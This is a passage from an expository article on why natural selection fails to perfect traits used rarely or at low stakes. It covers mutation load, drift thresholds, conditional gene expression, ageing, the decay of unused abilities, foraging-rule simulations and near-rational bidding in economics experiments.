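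Other commentators thought that Keller and Miller had dismissed possible benefits too quickly. Klimkeit and Bradshaw (2006) suggested that variants that harm some people may help their relatives, who carry fewer of them. Crespi (2006), in *The natural selection of psychosis*, attributed psychosis to harmful side effects of strong selection for other traits. *Genes for susceptibility to mental disorder are not mental disorder* (2006) also argued that balancing selection remained a possible explanation. In their reply, *An evolutionary framework for mental disorders*, Keller and Miller allowed for recent genetic change and evolutionary arms races.

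Later genetic evidence mostly counts against the proposed benefits. *Reproductive fitness and genetic risk of psychiatric disorders in the general population* (2017) examined 150,656 Icelanders who had not been diagnosed with the disorders it covered. If risk variants helped healthy carriers, people with many of them should have had more children. The study found no such advantage for variants linked to schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. People with a higher genetic risk of autism had fewer children, while those with a higher genetic risk of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) had more. However, family size in modern Iceland is only a rough guide to fitness among human ancestors.

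The study also found that selection acts more strongly against rare deletions and duplications of DNA that substantially raise the risk of psychiatric illness than against common risk variants. Keller and Miller expected harmful variants to be rare, so their explanation fits the rare variants better. *Genomic insights into schizophrenia* (2023) favours explaining the common variants by a combination of mutation, weak selection and drift. It reports little evidence that selection has promoted them, though it doesn't rule out balancing selection for some genes. *Genomic Variation, Evolvability, and the Paradox of Mental Illness* (2021) says that the idea that mental illness is a side effect of human brain evolution lacks empirical support. This evidence all concerns psychiatric disorders, so it bears only indirectly on intelligence or everyday decisions.

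### How much information selection can maintain

If every functional DNA letter adds to the mutation load, the load might limit how many such letters a species can have, and so how precisely its genes can specify a brain. *The Case for Junk DNA* (2014) used this reasoning to suggest that at most 10% of the human genome is functional.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky attempted a more specific calculation in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007). If two parents have four children and two survive, selection eliminates half the possibilities, which is one bit of information. Yudkowsky argued that a mammal species can gain at most about one bit per generation in total. He also assumed that removing each harmful mutation takes one death. With one copying error per 100 million DNA letters per generation, one bit of selection could then maintain only 100 million letters,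 or 25 megabytes.

Yudkowsky's own simulation contradicted this, and he withdrew the calculation in an addendum. In *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, he later traced the error to the assumption about deaths. Individuals with more harmful mutations are more likely to die, so one death can remove several more mutations than average.

If the average individual has n harmful mutations, individuals typically differ by about √n, and eliminating the worse half of the population lowers the average by about that much. Each generation adds about μG new mutations, where μ is the mutation rate per letter and G is the number of functional letters. Selection therefore balances mutation when μG is roughly √G, or G is roughly 1/μ². For a μ of one in 100 million, that G far exceeds the three billion letters of the human genome. The estimate is very rough and assumes that selection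 always removes exactly the least fit half.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, derived a general limit on how quickly selection can add information. They define information by comparing how likely each outcome is with and without selection. Suppose a DNA site has two variants that are equally likely without selection. The site holds one bit if selection always puts the better variant in place, but only about 0.08 bits if the better variant is there two-thirds of the time.

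The limit depends on how unequally individuals reproduce. Let x be the share of the population with a given set of genes and w their fitness divided by the average. The cost of selection, C, is the sum of x·w·log₂(w) over all the sets of genes present. It is zero if everyone has the same expected number of offspring, and one bit if half the population has no offspring and the other half has equal chances. In a population of N individuals, the information gained per generation is at most

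k × N × C,

where k is 1 for asexual species and 2 for sexual species in which selection affects both parents. The N appears because selection influences the parentage of every offspring, and each choice of a parent can add up to C bits. Yudkowsky's calculation allowed one bit for the whole population where this limit allows N or 2N.

Evolution approaches the limit only when selection on each gene is weak. Much of the effect of strong selection is to make a variant spread faster, which adds no information about which variant prevails. In the extreme case where a new variant takes over in a single generation, selection gains only one bit per unit of cost, compared with up to N bits when selection is weak. Hledík and colleagues calculate that a population of 10,000 could in theory accumulate 600 million bits, a tenth of the human genome's capacity, in a million generations. They doubt this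 happened, because some selection was probably strong and its direction may often have reversed.

Hledík and colleagues then simulated how much information weak selection can maintain against mutation and drift. The population had 40 individuals, each with 1,000 sites. Each site had two possible variants, and the better one raised fitness by 1%. Each offspring inherited a random mixture of two parents' variants. The population size multiplied by the fitness advantage (Ns) was only 0.4, so drift strongly affected every site. The population started with random genomes and evolved for 5,000 generations before the researchers measured it over another 200,000.

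The better variant was in place only about 67% of the time at any one site, which amounts to 0.088 bits. But across 1,000 sites, genomes averaged about 670 better variants instead of the 500 expected by chance. Random genomes typically differ from 500 by only about 16, so getting 670 by chance is roughly as unlikely as flipping 88 heads in a row. Maintaining these 88 bits took only 0.0012 bits of selection per generation, with fitness typically varying by about 4% between individuals. Nearly neutral genes can therefore hold a trait far from random, despite the drift barrier.

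In further simulations without mixing of the parents' genes, populations maintained less information at any given cost, because sites interfered with one another. In a study of gene regulation in *Genetic information and biological optimization*, Hledik (2024) found that larger populations maintain more genetic information and reach higher fitness.

The simulated trait also had a very large effect on fitness. An individual with all 1,000 better variants would have been about 21,000 times as fit as one with none. Spreading a trait across many genes doesn't help selection maintain it when the trait matters little, because each gene then accounts for only a small part of an already small advantage.

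Suppose that 1,000 sites determine what an animal does in the rare low-stakes situation, and that the difference between the worst and best rules is s = 0.00001. Each site then has an s of one in 100 million. Hledík and colleagues find that selection this weak raises the better variant's average share above one half by about Ns/2. In a population of 10,000, the average animal would have 500.05 better variants instead of 500. In a population of a million it would have 505, which is still well within the range of random genomes. But if a single site carried the whole advantage, selection in a population that large would almost always keep the better variant in place.

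## Decisions that few individuals ever face

Every animal carries genes that it never uses. A worker ant has the genes for a queen's body and behaviour, and an animal that dies young has genes that would have affected it only in old age. Biologists call this conditional expression. Every individual carries the gene, but only a fraction φ, called the encounter rate, uses it and exposes it to selection.

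A harmful mutation in a gene that only some individuals use has a selection coefficient s = φ × c, where φ is the fraction of individuals that use the gene and c is the fitness each user loses. In a species with an Ne of 100,000, mutations are effectively neutral when s is well below 0.0000025. If everyone uses the gene, a mutation is effectively neutral when it reduces fitness by well below 0.00025%. If one individual in 1,000 uses it, the same is true of a mutation that reduces each user's fitness by well below 0.25%. As φ falls, mutations at more of the gene's DNA letters spread or disappear by drift, and eventually the gene may stop working altogether.

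Improvements also spread less often. In a population whose effective size (Ne) equals its actual size, a new variant that raises its user's fitness by 1% has about a 2% chance of spreading to the whole population if every carrier uses it, but only a 0.02% chance if one carrier in 100 does.

Restricting a gene's use to a few individuals makes the most difference in large populations, because small ones fail to remove many mildly harmful mutations anyway. When the effective population size (Ne) is 1,000, a mutation that lowers its user's fitness by 0.01% becomes fixed 0.81 times as often as a neutral one. If only one individual in 100 uses the gene, the ratio rises to almost 1. When Ne is 100,000, the same restriction raises the ratio from almost zero to 0.81.

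As mutations build up, the trait works less well for the individuals that finally need it. The ability of one set of genes to produce different traits in different conditions is called plasticity, so this cost is the plasticity load. In the simplest model of mutation–selection balance, a share μ/(φc) of copies is broken, where μ is the mutation rate. Each broken copy costs its user c, so the individuals that need the trait lose an average of

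μ/φ.

With a μ of 0.00001, individuals who need the trait lose 0.001% of their fitness if everyone needs it and 1% if one individual in 1,000 does. As before, the balance exists only while φc is larger than μ.

### Why selection does little for the old

Ageing is the best-known case of weak selection on traits that matter only in conditions few individuals meet. In 1952 the biologist Peter Medawar argued that even animals that never aged would die of accidents, infections and predators. Few would reach a great age, so a mutation that caused harm only at that age would hardly reduce how many offspring its carriers had.

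If animals have an 80% chance of surviving each year, however old they are, about 11% reach the age of 10, 1.2% reach 20, and one in 7,500 reaches 40. If they also reproduce at a steady rate, a 20-year-old can expect as many further offspring as a newborn. A mutation that kills at 20 therefore reduces its carriers' average number of offspring by 1.2%, and one that kills at 40 reduces it by 0.013%.

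W. D. Hamilton put this into a general form in 1966. In a population of constant size, the strength of selection on survival at age a is proportional to

the sum of l(x) × m(x) over all ages x above a,

where l(x) is the chance of surviving to age x and m(x) is the average number of offspring at that age. The sum is the number of offspring that a newborn can expect to have after age a. It falls during the reproductive years and is zero once reproduction ends, unless older animals help their relatives.

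Ageing may be caused by mutations that act only late in life, but George Williams proposed in 1957 that it may also be caused by genetic variants that help the young and harm the old. Selection can favour such a variant even if the late harm is severe, because so few individuals live to suffer it. Poor performance in a rare situation may likewise be a side effect of doing well in a common one.

### Situations that are rare in place or in time

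Selection is about equally weak whether few members of each generation meet a situation or whole generations never meet it. In mathematical models, this holds even when the situation occurs only in certain places and few individuals move between them. Wang and DuBose also found that conditional traits decay similarly under both kinds of rarity.

King and Hadfield (2019), in *The evolution of phenotypic plasticity when environments fluctuate in time and space*, explain that selection on parents prepares offspring for the conditions they will face when those conditions closely resemble the ones their parents met. The resemblance is strong if conditions change slowly or if offspring stay where they were born. Even so, according to Via and Lande (1985), a trait evolves towards its optimum much more slowly in a rare environment than in a common one.

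Changing conditions can also reverse selection before a variant spreads through the whole population. In a population of 10,000, selection alone would need about 2,000 generations to spread a variant with a 1% advantage from a single copy to every member. If conditions switch every 200 generations, turning the advantage into an equal disadvantage, a variant that starts at 1% of gene copies rises to about 7% and then falls back to 1%. The population adapts to neither set of conditions, even though selection is strong throughout.

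If one set of conditions holds 60% of the time, the variant suited to it has an average advantage of 0.2%. That variant can therefore take over, even though selection favours the other variant just as strongly whenever the other conditions return.

An animal that could recognise the conditions and switch its behaviour would avoid this problem. But when conditions last for many generations, selection in any one generation does not favour the ability to switch. *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against* (Rago, Kouvaris and colleagues, 2019) suggests that the ability can still evolve as a by-product of slow adaptation. Populations that adapt quickly instead follow whatever is best at the moment.

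### How long an unused ability lasts

Mutations can destroy an ability that goes unused for a long time, such as a bird's defences against a parasite that has disappeared. In *The loss of adaptive plasticity during long periods of environmental stasis* (2007), Masel, King and Maughan calculated how long such an ability survives. In their model, mutations disable the ability at a rate m per generation, and individuals without it have an advantage s. The environment changes with probability θ per generation, killing every individual that lacks the ability.

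The average time until a population loses an ability that it never needs depends mainly on

1/(m + s/2).

Population size has little effect because the time increases only with its logarithm. Mutation works against the ability in populations of every size, as does any reduction in fitness from keeping it.

In a sufficiently large population, the ability lasts at least 100 million generations on average if this time is more than 18 times the average gap between changes, 1/θ. In a group of linked populations, 1.3 times the gap is enough.

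If m is 0.00001 and losing the ability brings no advantage, 1/(m + s/2) is 100,000 generations. A single population then keeps the ability if its members need it at least once every 5,600 generations or so. If losing the ability brings an advantage of 0.1%, the time falls to about 2,000 generations, and the population keeps the ability only if its members need it at least once every 110 generations or so. These figures apply when every individual without the ability dies the first time it is needed. After a milder event, some of those individuals would survive and pass on their broken genes.

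An unused ability also lasts longer if its genes contribute to another trait that is in regular use. Wang and DuBose simulated a population of 1,000 individuals that went 50 generations without using a conditional trait. The trait decayed quickly when its genes had no other function, and more slowly the more they contributed to a trait in constant use. When the genetic overlap between the two traits could evolve, it tended to shrink during disuse, and the conditional trait decayed faster.

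### A simulation of bacteria in two environments

In *Stochasticity and Environmental Switching Shape Quorum Sensing Evolution in Bacterial Populations*, Kumar and Shih (2026) examined a less extreme case of rarity. They simulated 2,500 bacteria that coordinate their behaviour by releasing two chemical signals, each useful in one of two environments. Chance determined the environment in each generation. The bacteria evolved in how easily each signal passed through their cell membranes. High permeability helped cells correct one another's errors, but it used energy.

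| Share of generations in the rarer environment | Trait for the rarer environment | Trait for the commoner environment |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.008 | 0.131 |
| 20% | 0.020 | 0.119 |
| 30% | 0.039 | 0.101 |
| 40% | 0.055 | 0.085 |

Kumar and Shih confidently attribute a trait's value to selection only if it exceeds 0.03, nearly three times the highest value that any trait reached without selection. When the rarer environment made up 10% of generations, its trait was barely distinguishable from one under no selection. The trait's value rose gradually as that environment became more common, and passed 0.03 when the environment made up just over 25% of generations. At 20%, the value was already higher than in any of 200 trials without selection, so selection had some effect even below 0.03.

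An environment that occurs one generation in ten is not very rare, and its infrequency alone would make selection only ten times weaker. The trait did so badly partly because the model makes it decay. Permeability to a signal shrinks by 0.2% of its value in each generation that the signal is unused, and maintaining both traits lowers a cell's fitness in every generation. Kumar and Shih acknowledge that they imposed the rate of decay, which helps determine how low the rare trait stays.

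The result also depends on how much the level of the idle signal varies between cells. With enough variation, the trait passed 0.03 even when its environment made up 20% of generations. The 25% figure therefore applies to this model and isn't a general threshold for when selection can maintain a trait.

### Genes that only some individuals use

If selection is weaker on genes used only in certain conditions, rarely active genes should contain more harmful variants and evolve faster. The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* offers a good test. It lives in soil as single cells until food runs out, when the cells gather into a body with a stalk and spores. The cells in the stalk die. Many generations of single-celled life pass between gatherings.

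de Oliveira, Castillo Morales and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional expression explains molecular evolution of social genes in a microbe*, compared the genomes of 67 strains. They identified 1,650 genes with more than 90% of their activity in the social stage. These genes varied more between strains than other genes did and had evolved faster. In 79 of them, at least one strain had a mutation that cut the protein short, whereas random sets of the same number of genes usually contained between 46 and 72 such cases.

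Conflict might also explain fast evolution, because strains that gather together compete to become spores rather than stalk. But an evolutionary arms race should reduce variation, as each successful new variant replaces the others. Selection that maintains several competing strategies would increase variation mainly at sites that alter proteins. The social genes also varied more at silent sites, where changes don't affect the protein. Genes that were inactive throughout the life cycle, and so are presumably used in other conditions, showed the same pattern, though they have no obvious role in social conflict.

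A higher mutation rate in the social genes could explain their extra silent variation, but not why a larger share of their changes altered proteins. Variation was also high among the social genes whose sequence and pattern of activity had been conserved during evolution, so the genes were not simply unnecessary. But in this smaller group, the rate of protein changes relative to silent changes was no longer significantly higher.

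Many insects develop into one of several forms. In the dung beetle *Onthophagus nigriventris*, large males grow a horn up to 16 millimetres long, while small males grow none. *Insights into the Development and Evolution of Exaggerated Traits* (Warren, Vera and colleagues, 2014) found signs of weakened selection in genes whose activity differs between horned and hornless males. But a few genes that were especially active in growing horns showed recent selection for new variants. Males fight over females with their horns, so a gene that only some individuals use can still evolve under strong selection if the stakes are high.

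Pea aphids are a more extreme case. Sexual lineages produce males and egg-laying females each autumn. Some lineages have lost sexual reproduction but still produce a few males, which rarely find a mate because the sexual females live in regions with colder winters. Defendini, Prunier-Leterme and colleagues compared four lineages of each kind in *The release of sexual conflict after sex loss* (2025) and found that gene activity in males from the asexual lineages had shifted towards the pattern of asexual females. Earlier work had found that some of these males' traits had deteriorated slightly.

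This is consistent with weak selection on males, but selection on females could produce the same shift. In sexual lineages, a change that benefits females may not spread because it harms males, but it can spread once males hardly reproduce. Defendini and colleagues also found that genes normally used in ovaries and testes were unusually active in both males and females of the asexual lineages. They suggest weakened selection or faulty gene regulation as possible causes.

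### Which came first, fast evolution or rare use?

In ants and bees, genes that are more active in queens or in workers evolve faster than genes that are equally active in both. Helanterä and Uller (2014), in *Neutral and adaptive explanations for an association between caste-biased gene expression*, point out that weak selection on a gene may cause this difference in activity rather than result from it. A gene under weak selection accumulates mutations both in its protein and in the DNA that controls when it is active, and by chance it may become more active in one caste. Such genes may also evolve new roles, because they already contain more variation.

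The two explanations differ in timing. If rare use weakens selection, a gene should begin to evolve faster after it becomes specific to one caste. If evolution recruits genes that already change quickly, the fast evolution should come before that. Comparisons between fire ants and a solitary wasp suggest that many caste-biased genes were evolving quickly before castes existed, and toads with two forms of tadpole show a similar pattern. In fire ants, the activity of these genes also varies widely within each caste, as expected if selection had never controlled them tightly.

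Other evidence suggests that rare use weakens selection. In pea aphids, genes associated with the rarer forms evolve faster than those associated with the more common ones. Helanterä and Uller also describe how the two processes could reinforce each other. A gene under weak selection could become inactive in one caste by chance, which would expose it to even less selection. Overall, they favour explanations based on drift, but they consider the data limited.

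Social insects are also an imperfect test, because very few of their genes are active in only one caste. Workers influence evolution mostly through the relatives they help, so selection on worker genes depends on kinship as well as on how many individuals use those genes. This selection can still be effective. Honeybees, for example, show widespread selection for new variants in genes that are more active in workers.

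Evidence from the fright response in fish is similarly mixed. *Comparative Genomics Reveals Accelerated Evolution of Fright Reaction Genes in Ostariophysan Fishes* found signs of selection for new variants in some of the genes whose activity changes when fish take fright, and signs of weakened selection in many others. A fish may seldom need this response, but failing to escape can be fatal, so we wouldn't necessarily expect selection on the response as a whole to be weak.

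### Tadpoles that rarely hunt

The genetic studies don't show whether animals perform worse in situations their ancestors seldom met. Levis and Pfennig (2019), in *Plasticity-led evolution*, tested this with tadpoles of the plains spadefoot toad. Most develop into omnivores, but eating shrimp or other tadpoles can turn them into carnivores with large jaw muscles. About 20% become carnivores in most populations, compared with about 95% where the species shares ponds with a related toad.

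Levis and Pfennig bred toads from both kinds of population and put one tadpole from each kind in each tank, where the two competed for food for ten days. On a diet of shrimp, the tadpole from the mostly carnivorous populations grew more in 35 of 51 tanks. On plant-based food, the other tadpole grew more in 31 of 51. Chance alone would produce a result at least this lopsided in the predicted direction less than 1% of the time for the shrimp, but about 8% of the time for the plant-based food.

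The tadpoles from mostly carnivorous populations also caught and ate shrimp faster, and they had more carnivore-like features even before they had eaten any. One would expect this if selection improves a skill more when more individuals use it.

However, frequency may not be the only cause. The related toad competes for the omnivores' food, so being a good carnivore probably matters more where the two species live together. All the mostly carnivorous toads also came from one valley in Arizona. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a higher φ from the effects of higher stakes or other local differences.

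### When weaker selection speeds adaptation

Weak selection usually slows improvement, but it can help when an adaptation needs several mutations that are harmful on their own, because strong selection removes the early mutations before the others arise. *Relaxed selection can speed the evolution of complex adaptations* (Draghi, Ogbunugafor and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem in asexual organisms.

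Suppose that an adaptation needs three mutations. Each of the first two lowers fitness by δ, and all three together raise it by s. If N is the population size and μ the mutation rate, the average wait for a successful combination is about

2δ²(1 + s) / (Nμ³s)

generations, provided that δ is large enough for selection to keep the incomplete combinations rare. The harm δ appears squared because selection acts against carriers of one mutation and again against carriers of two. If all selection becomes ten times weaker, δ² falls a hundredfold while s falls only tenfold, so the wait becomes about ten times shorter. When the adaptation needs only two mutations, the two effects roughly cancel and weaker selection makes little difference.

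Draghi and colleagues then simulated populations spread across several environments, each requiring its own complex adaptation. A population facing ten environments typically evolved more than four of the ten adaptations, while a population in a single environment had only about a 10% chance of evolving the one it needed in the same time. The model doesn't allow later mutations to undo an adaptation, so it shows how quickly one can arise under weak selection but not how long it would last.

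## Decisions where a mistake costs little

Selection can also fail to correct a mistake that every animal makes, if the mistake does little enough harm to survival and reproduction. Many decisions are about amounts, such as how long to stay at a berry bush or how much fat to store for winter. An animal that comes close to the best amount usually does almost as well as one that gets it exactly right.

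The reason lies in the shape of the curve that relates fitness to the amount. If the curve is smooth, it is level at its peak, so small steps away from the peak barely lower fitness. Let k be the proportion of fitness lost at a distance of one unit from the best amount. At a distance of d units, an animal loses about

k × d².

If a deviation of one unit costs 1%, half a unit costs 0.25% and a tenth of a unit costs 0.01%.

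Some fitness curves are not smooth. A bird that needs ten units of fat to survive the night will die if it stores nine, but loses little by storing eleven. If the peak is a sharp corner, the loss is proportional to the deviation, so a deviation of a tenth of a unit reduces fitness by 0.1%, instead of the 0.01% at a smooth peak.

The average loss from choosing between separate options, such as two foods, often follows the same square law. An animal that slightly misjudges the foods' values chooses wrongly only when those values are nearly equal. Halving its error roughly halves both the number of wrong choices and the average loss from each, so the total loss falls to about a quarter.

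Even a well-adapted brain should therefore make many of its mistakes between nearly equal options. *Sensory perception relies on fitness-maximizing codes* describes a version of this problem from economics, in which an animal can distinguish only a limited number of levels of value and can't tell apart two options on the same level. The animal makes the fewest mistakes if the density of levels is proportional to how common each value is, so that values 1,000 times rarer get levels 1,000 times sparser. But it loses the least reward if those levels are only 100 times sparser, because wider levels make mistakes larger as well as more frequent. A cluster of low-stakes mistakes can thus result from a sensible use of limited capacity, and isn't by itself evidence of weak selection.

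### How far a rule can stray from its optimum

An animal loses k × d² only if it meets the situation, so the average loss is φ × k × d², where φ is the encounter rate. Drift largely decides the outcome when this loss is well below about 1/(4Ne), where Ne is the effective population size. Setting the two equal and solving for d gives

d = 1 / (2√(Ne × φ × k)).

If mutations are equally likely to raise or lower the trait, this is also how far a population typically drifts to either side of its optimum. The table assumes that a deviation of one unit lowers fitness by 1%.

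| Who meets the situation | Typical deviation, Ne = 10,000 | Resulting loss to those who meet it | Typical deviation, Ne = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.05 units | 0.0025% | 0.005 units |
| 1 in 100 | 0.5 units | 0.25% | 0.05 units |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 units | 25% | 0.5 units |

The typical deviation grows only tenfold when a situation becomes 100 times rarer. The formula also matches the square-root relationship with population size in Lynch and Menor's simulations.

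The loss to those who meet the situation is 1/(4Ne × φ), which does not depend on k. If fitness falls more gently around the peak, the population strays further from the optimum until it loses the same amount. If k is 100 times smaller, for example, behaviour strays ten times as far. We can therefore tell little about the cost of an animal's error from its size unless we also know the shape of the curve.

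### The cost of one wrong act

To measure the harm a mistake does, biologists have to convert meals, risks and injuries into offspring. In *Optimality Models in Behavioural Biology*, McNamara, Houston and Collins use reproductive value, the expected number of surviving offspring an animal in a given state will have from now on if it behaves optimally. The value of an act is the number of surviving offspring it produces at once plus the average reproductive value of the states it may lead to, counting death as zero.

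The canonical cost of an act, a term from John McNamara and Alasdair Houston, is the value of the best available act minus the value of the act taken. It is the fitness an animal loses if it makes one mistake and then behaves optimally for the rest of its life.

McNamara and colleagues use the example of a vole that can stay under cover or come out for food and risk meeting a predator. Suppose the risk of death is 5% and the vole's expected number of future offspring is as follows.

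| Vole's energy reserves | If it stays | If it feeds and survives | If it comes out, allowing for the risk | Canonical cost of the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.40 | 1.90 | 1.81 | 0.41, for staying |
| Middling | 1.88 | 1.99 | 1.89 | 0.01, for staying |
| High | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 0.08, for coming out |

A hungry vole should come out and a well-fed one should stay in. At some level of hunger in between, both choices are equally good, so a vole near that level loses almost nothing by making the wrong one.

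An animal with a faulty rule will keep making mistakes after the first. Its expected total loss is the sum of the canonical costs of all its mistakes, each measured in the animal's state at the time. The vole with middling reserves loses 0.01 offspring by staying under cover once. If it always stays, its reserves run down and each further refusal to feed loses it more offspring, until it starves.

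### Twenty genes for one decision

*Evolution of a flexible rule for foraging that copes with environmental variation* (Higginson, Fawcett and Houston, 2015) used simulated small birds in winter to study how selection shapes a rule when some of its details hardly matter. In each of 2,000 time steps, a bird either foraged or rested. It used one unit of energy per step, gained four units from each item of food, and died if its reserves reached zero. Predators could kill it only while it foraged, and heavier birds were easier to catch. The probability of finding food in a step of foraging was set at random each generation, between 25% and 75%, and every bird knew it.

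The birds' rule consisted of 20 genes, each covering a twentieth of that range. Each gene set a target between 0 and 200 units of energy, and the bird foraged when its reserves were below the target and rested when they were above it. Mutations could change a target by one unit or switch a gene on or off. If a gene was off, the bird used the target of the nearest active gene that covered scarcer food. The population of 2,000 birds reproduced asexually. For each new bird, the program picked two candidates at random and made the longer-lived one the parent.

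After a million generations, an average of eight of the 20 genes were inactive, even when active genes carried no fitness penalty. The number was about the same whether the population started with one active gene or with all 20 set to their best values. The birds still behaved almost optimally, because the remaining 12 genes supplied targets that were nearly right for the gaps the inactive genes left. Different runs lost different genes, as expected from drift.

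Higginson and colleagues explain that each level of food supply came up only about once in 20 generations, so φ was about 0.05. These birds had one copy of each gene, so the threshold for effective neutrality was about 1/(2Ne), or 0.00025 if Ne was 2,000. Losing a gene was therefore effectively neutral if it lowered fitness by much less than 0.5% in the generations that used it.

Mutation also made useful genes easier to lose than to regain. A single mutation could switch off a useful gene, but a gene that switched back on started with its neighbour's target and brought no benefit until another mutation improved that target.

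Higginson and colleagues then made active genes use energy. When a full set of 20 active genes raised a bird's energy use by 5%, only about four stayed active. About 30% of the genes for the poorer half of the range of food supply remained active, compared with 6% of those for the richer half. A slightly wrong reserve target does more damage when food is scarce, because long runs without food are much more likely. When a full set raised energy use by 50%, only one or two genes stayed active, and birds with plentiful food tried to store more than five times the optimal reserves.

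Despite this, the birds survived almost as well as birds with the optimal rule unless food was very scarce. A more detailed rule would have been worse if its genes had required extra energy. When a full set of 20 genes raised energy use by 10% and the chance of finding food was 30%, about 80% of the birds that spent energy on all 20 died within 2,000 steps. Birds that spent extra energy only on the genes they had kept survived almost as well as birds that spent none.

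Only the runs in which genes used no energy are direct evidence that weak selection lets a rule decay. In the others, selection actively favoured a simpler rule, because a bird spent energy on each gene in every generation but needed it in only about one in 20. In both sets of runs, the rule ended up imprecise where precision brought little benefit, and Higginson and colleagues connect this to low canonical cost.

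They also suggest that the excess storage may help explain human obesity, since food is now more plentiful than it was during human evolution. The model is less convincing here because it leaves out the energy needed to carry fat. With a 70% chance of finding food, a bird gains an average of 2.8 units per step of foraging, so it must forage about 36% of the time to replace what it uses, whatever its target. A higher target adds only the foraging needed to build up the reserves and the greater danger of being heavy, so the model probably understates the disadvantage of storing too much.

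The direction of the error also depends on how the program handles inactive genes. When a gene was inactive and birds instead used the target from the nearest active gene for more plentiful food, they tended to store too little. The simulation is therefore better evidence about where a rule becomes less precise than about whether animals should be too fat or too thin.

### Different rules that work equally well

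When many rules succeed equally often, individuals can use different ones without any of them doing worse. Zhang and Geisler (2025), in *Optimal visual search with highly heuristic decision rules*, found an example in human vision. Four young men looked at 19 patches of visual noise for a quarter of a second. Half the time, one patch contained a small striped target. The men clicked on the target's location or reported that there was none.

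The optimal rule is to choose the location with the highest value of

ln p + d × R − d²/2,

where p is the probability that the target is there, R is the strength of the eye and brain's response to that patch, and d here stands for how detectable the target is at that location. For "no target", d is zero and only ln p remains. Detectability falls away from the centre of gaze and, in natural scenes, changes with every glance. Following the rule exactly would mean keeping track of 19 changing values of d.

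Zhang and Geisler simulated a much cruder searcher that used a single fixed d for every location. It was nearly as accurate as the optimal searcher for both fine and coarse targets, even when the true values of d changed randomly from trial to trial.

The men were right 69.8% of the time, slightly more often than the supposedly optimal searcher. Zhang and Geisler suggest that some of the noise in the brain raises or lowers the responses to all patches together. Such noise makes it harder to judge one patch alone but hardly affects comparisons between patches. They had calculated the optimum from tests on single patches, so this noise would have made their estimate too low. They consider this explanation plausible but not proved.

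A crude rule still fails badly if it gives weight to places where the target never appears or can't be seen, or ignores places where it may well be. The searcher also needs a reasonable idea of how often there is no target. Within those limits, people can make different errors without one person having a better strategy than another.

As with Bullock and Todd's mushroom rules, however, equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal fitness, because some errors reduce fitness more than others. Zhang and Geisler also speculate that selection could favour differences between members of a group, who would then be less likely to miss the same predator, but their experiment doesn't test this.

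### Near-rational firms and careless bidders

In 1985 the economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen used the same mathematics to study firms that are slow to change their prices. They called behaviour near-rational if it falls short of the best choice but the person or firm loses very little by it. Suppose a firm has no production costs and its sales fall in a straight line as its price rises. If it charges 10% more than the most profitable price, it sells 10% less but loses only 1% of its profit. If it charges 1% more, it loses 0.01% of its profit. Akerlof and Yellen argued that when many firms delay changing their prices, each loses little, but the delays together can cause large swings in output and employment.

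In *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, the economist Glenn Harrison (1989) applied a similar argument to laboratory auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays the amount bid. Volunteers usually bid more than would maximise their average earnings, and several economists took this as evidence that people dislike risk. Harrison objected that economists should measure the error by the expected earnings lost, not by how far the bid was from the predicted one. By that measure, he found the evidence too weak to reject the simple theory that bidders maximise their average earnings.

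Harrison (1994), in *Expected Utility Theory and the Experimentalists*, made the same objection to experiments on preference reversals, in which people choose one bet over another but demand a higher price to sell the one they rejected. When he repeated a well-known experiment with 14 students, 45% of the choices were reversals, but each cost an average of only 0.6 cents. The loss was this small partly because the experimenter paid for only one of each student's 18 decisions. In an earlier experiment of this type, the average loss would have been 11.6 cents per decision if every decision had counted. Dividing that by 18, which is the same calculation as φ × c, gives 0.64 cents.

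Harrison then made the two bets in each pair differ by $1 in average value, and the reversal rate fell to 10% among 25 students. A ten-cent difference didn't lower the rate. But a larger difference also makes the better bet easier to recognise, so the result doesn't show that higher stakes alone made people more consistent.

A cleaner test multiplies all the earnings and leaves the decision otherwise unchanged. *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions* (Cox, Smith and Walker, 1992) reports that tripling the earnings had no significant effect on bids. Multiplying them by up to 20 did not remove the overbidding either. Low stakes therefore don't seem to explain why people bid too much.

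The relative cost of a mistake affects how often people make it. In *Quantal Response Equilibrium and Overbidding in Private-Value Auctions*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey compared two auctions that differed in how much people lost by bidding too high. People overbid in both, but more often where it cost them less. Based on their estimates, the researchers attribute the overbidding to both random error and dislike of risk.

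These responses to money, like the hungry monkey's choices, happen within individual lives, so they are only an analogy for selection. A person may ignore half a cent because it isn't worth the effort of thinking, whereas selection fails to remove a small loss because drift is stronger.

### Small losses that add up

Cox and colleagues also pointed out that Harrison's small figures described the median bid, which rarely wins and so has little effect on earnings. In one series of auctions, bidders earned an average of $22.48 per experiment, but would have earned $48.42 if they had all bid as the theory for risk-neutral bidders predicts. This comparison appears to change everyone's bids at once, so it overstates what one bidder could gain by changing alone, which is the gain that matters for a new variant in a population. Still, the total loss can be large even when the loss on a typical occasion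 is negligible.

An animal that makes a mistake n times, losing a proportion c of its fitness each time, loses about n × c in total when that total is small. A mistake that reduces fitness by one part in 100,000 and happens every day for three years reduces it by about 1.1% overall. If Ne is 10,000, a daily mistake over the same three years reaches the threshold of 1/(4Ne) when each instance reduces fitness by only about one part in 44 million. The stakes in φ × c must therefore be the fitness lost over a whole lifetime, and few everyday habits are likely to qualify as low-stakes.

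The total also depends on whether the errors cancel. Suppose a bird's fitness depends on its fat at the end of a 100-day winter, and being one unit above or below the best amount reduces fitness by 1%. An error of 0.01 units on a single day reduces it by 0.0001%. If the bird eats 0.01 units too little every day, it ends up one unit short and loses 1%, 10,000 times the loss from a single day's error. If it is equally likely to eat 0.01 units too much or too little each day, it typically ends up about 0.1 units from the best amount and loses an average of 0.01%. When errors accumulate in this way, selection acts far more strongly against a small, constant bias than against random errors of the same size.

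## Hidden genetic variation and its release in new environments

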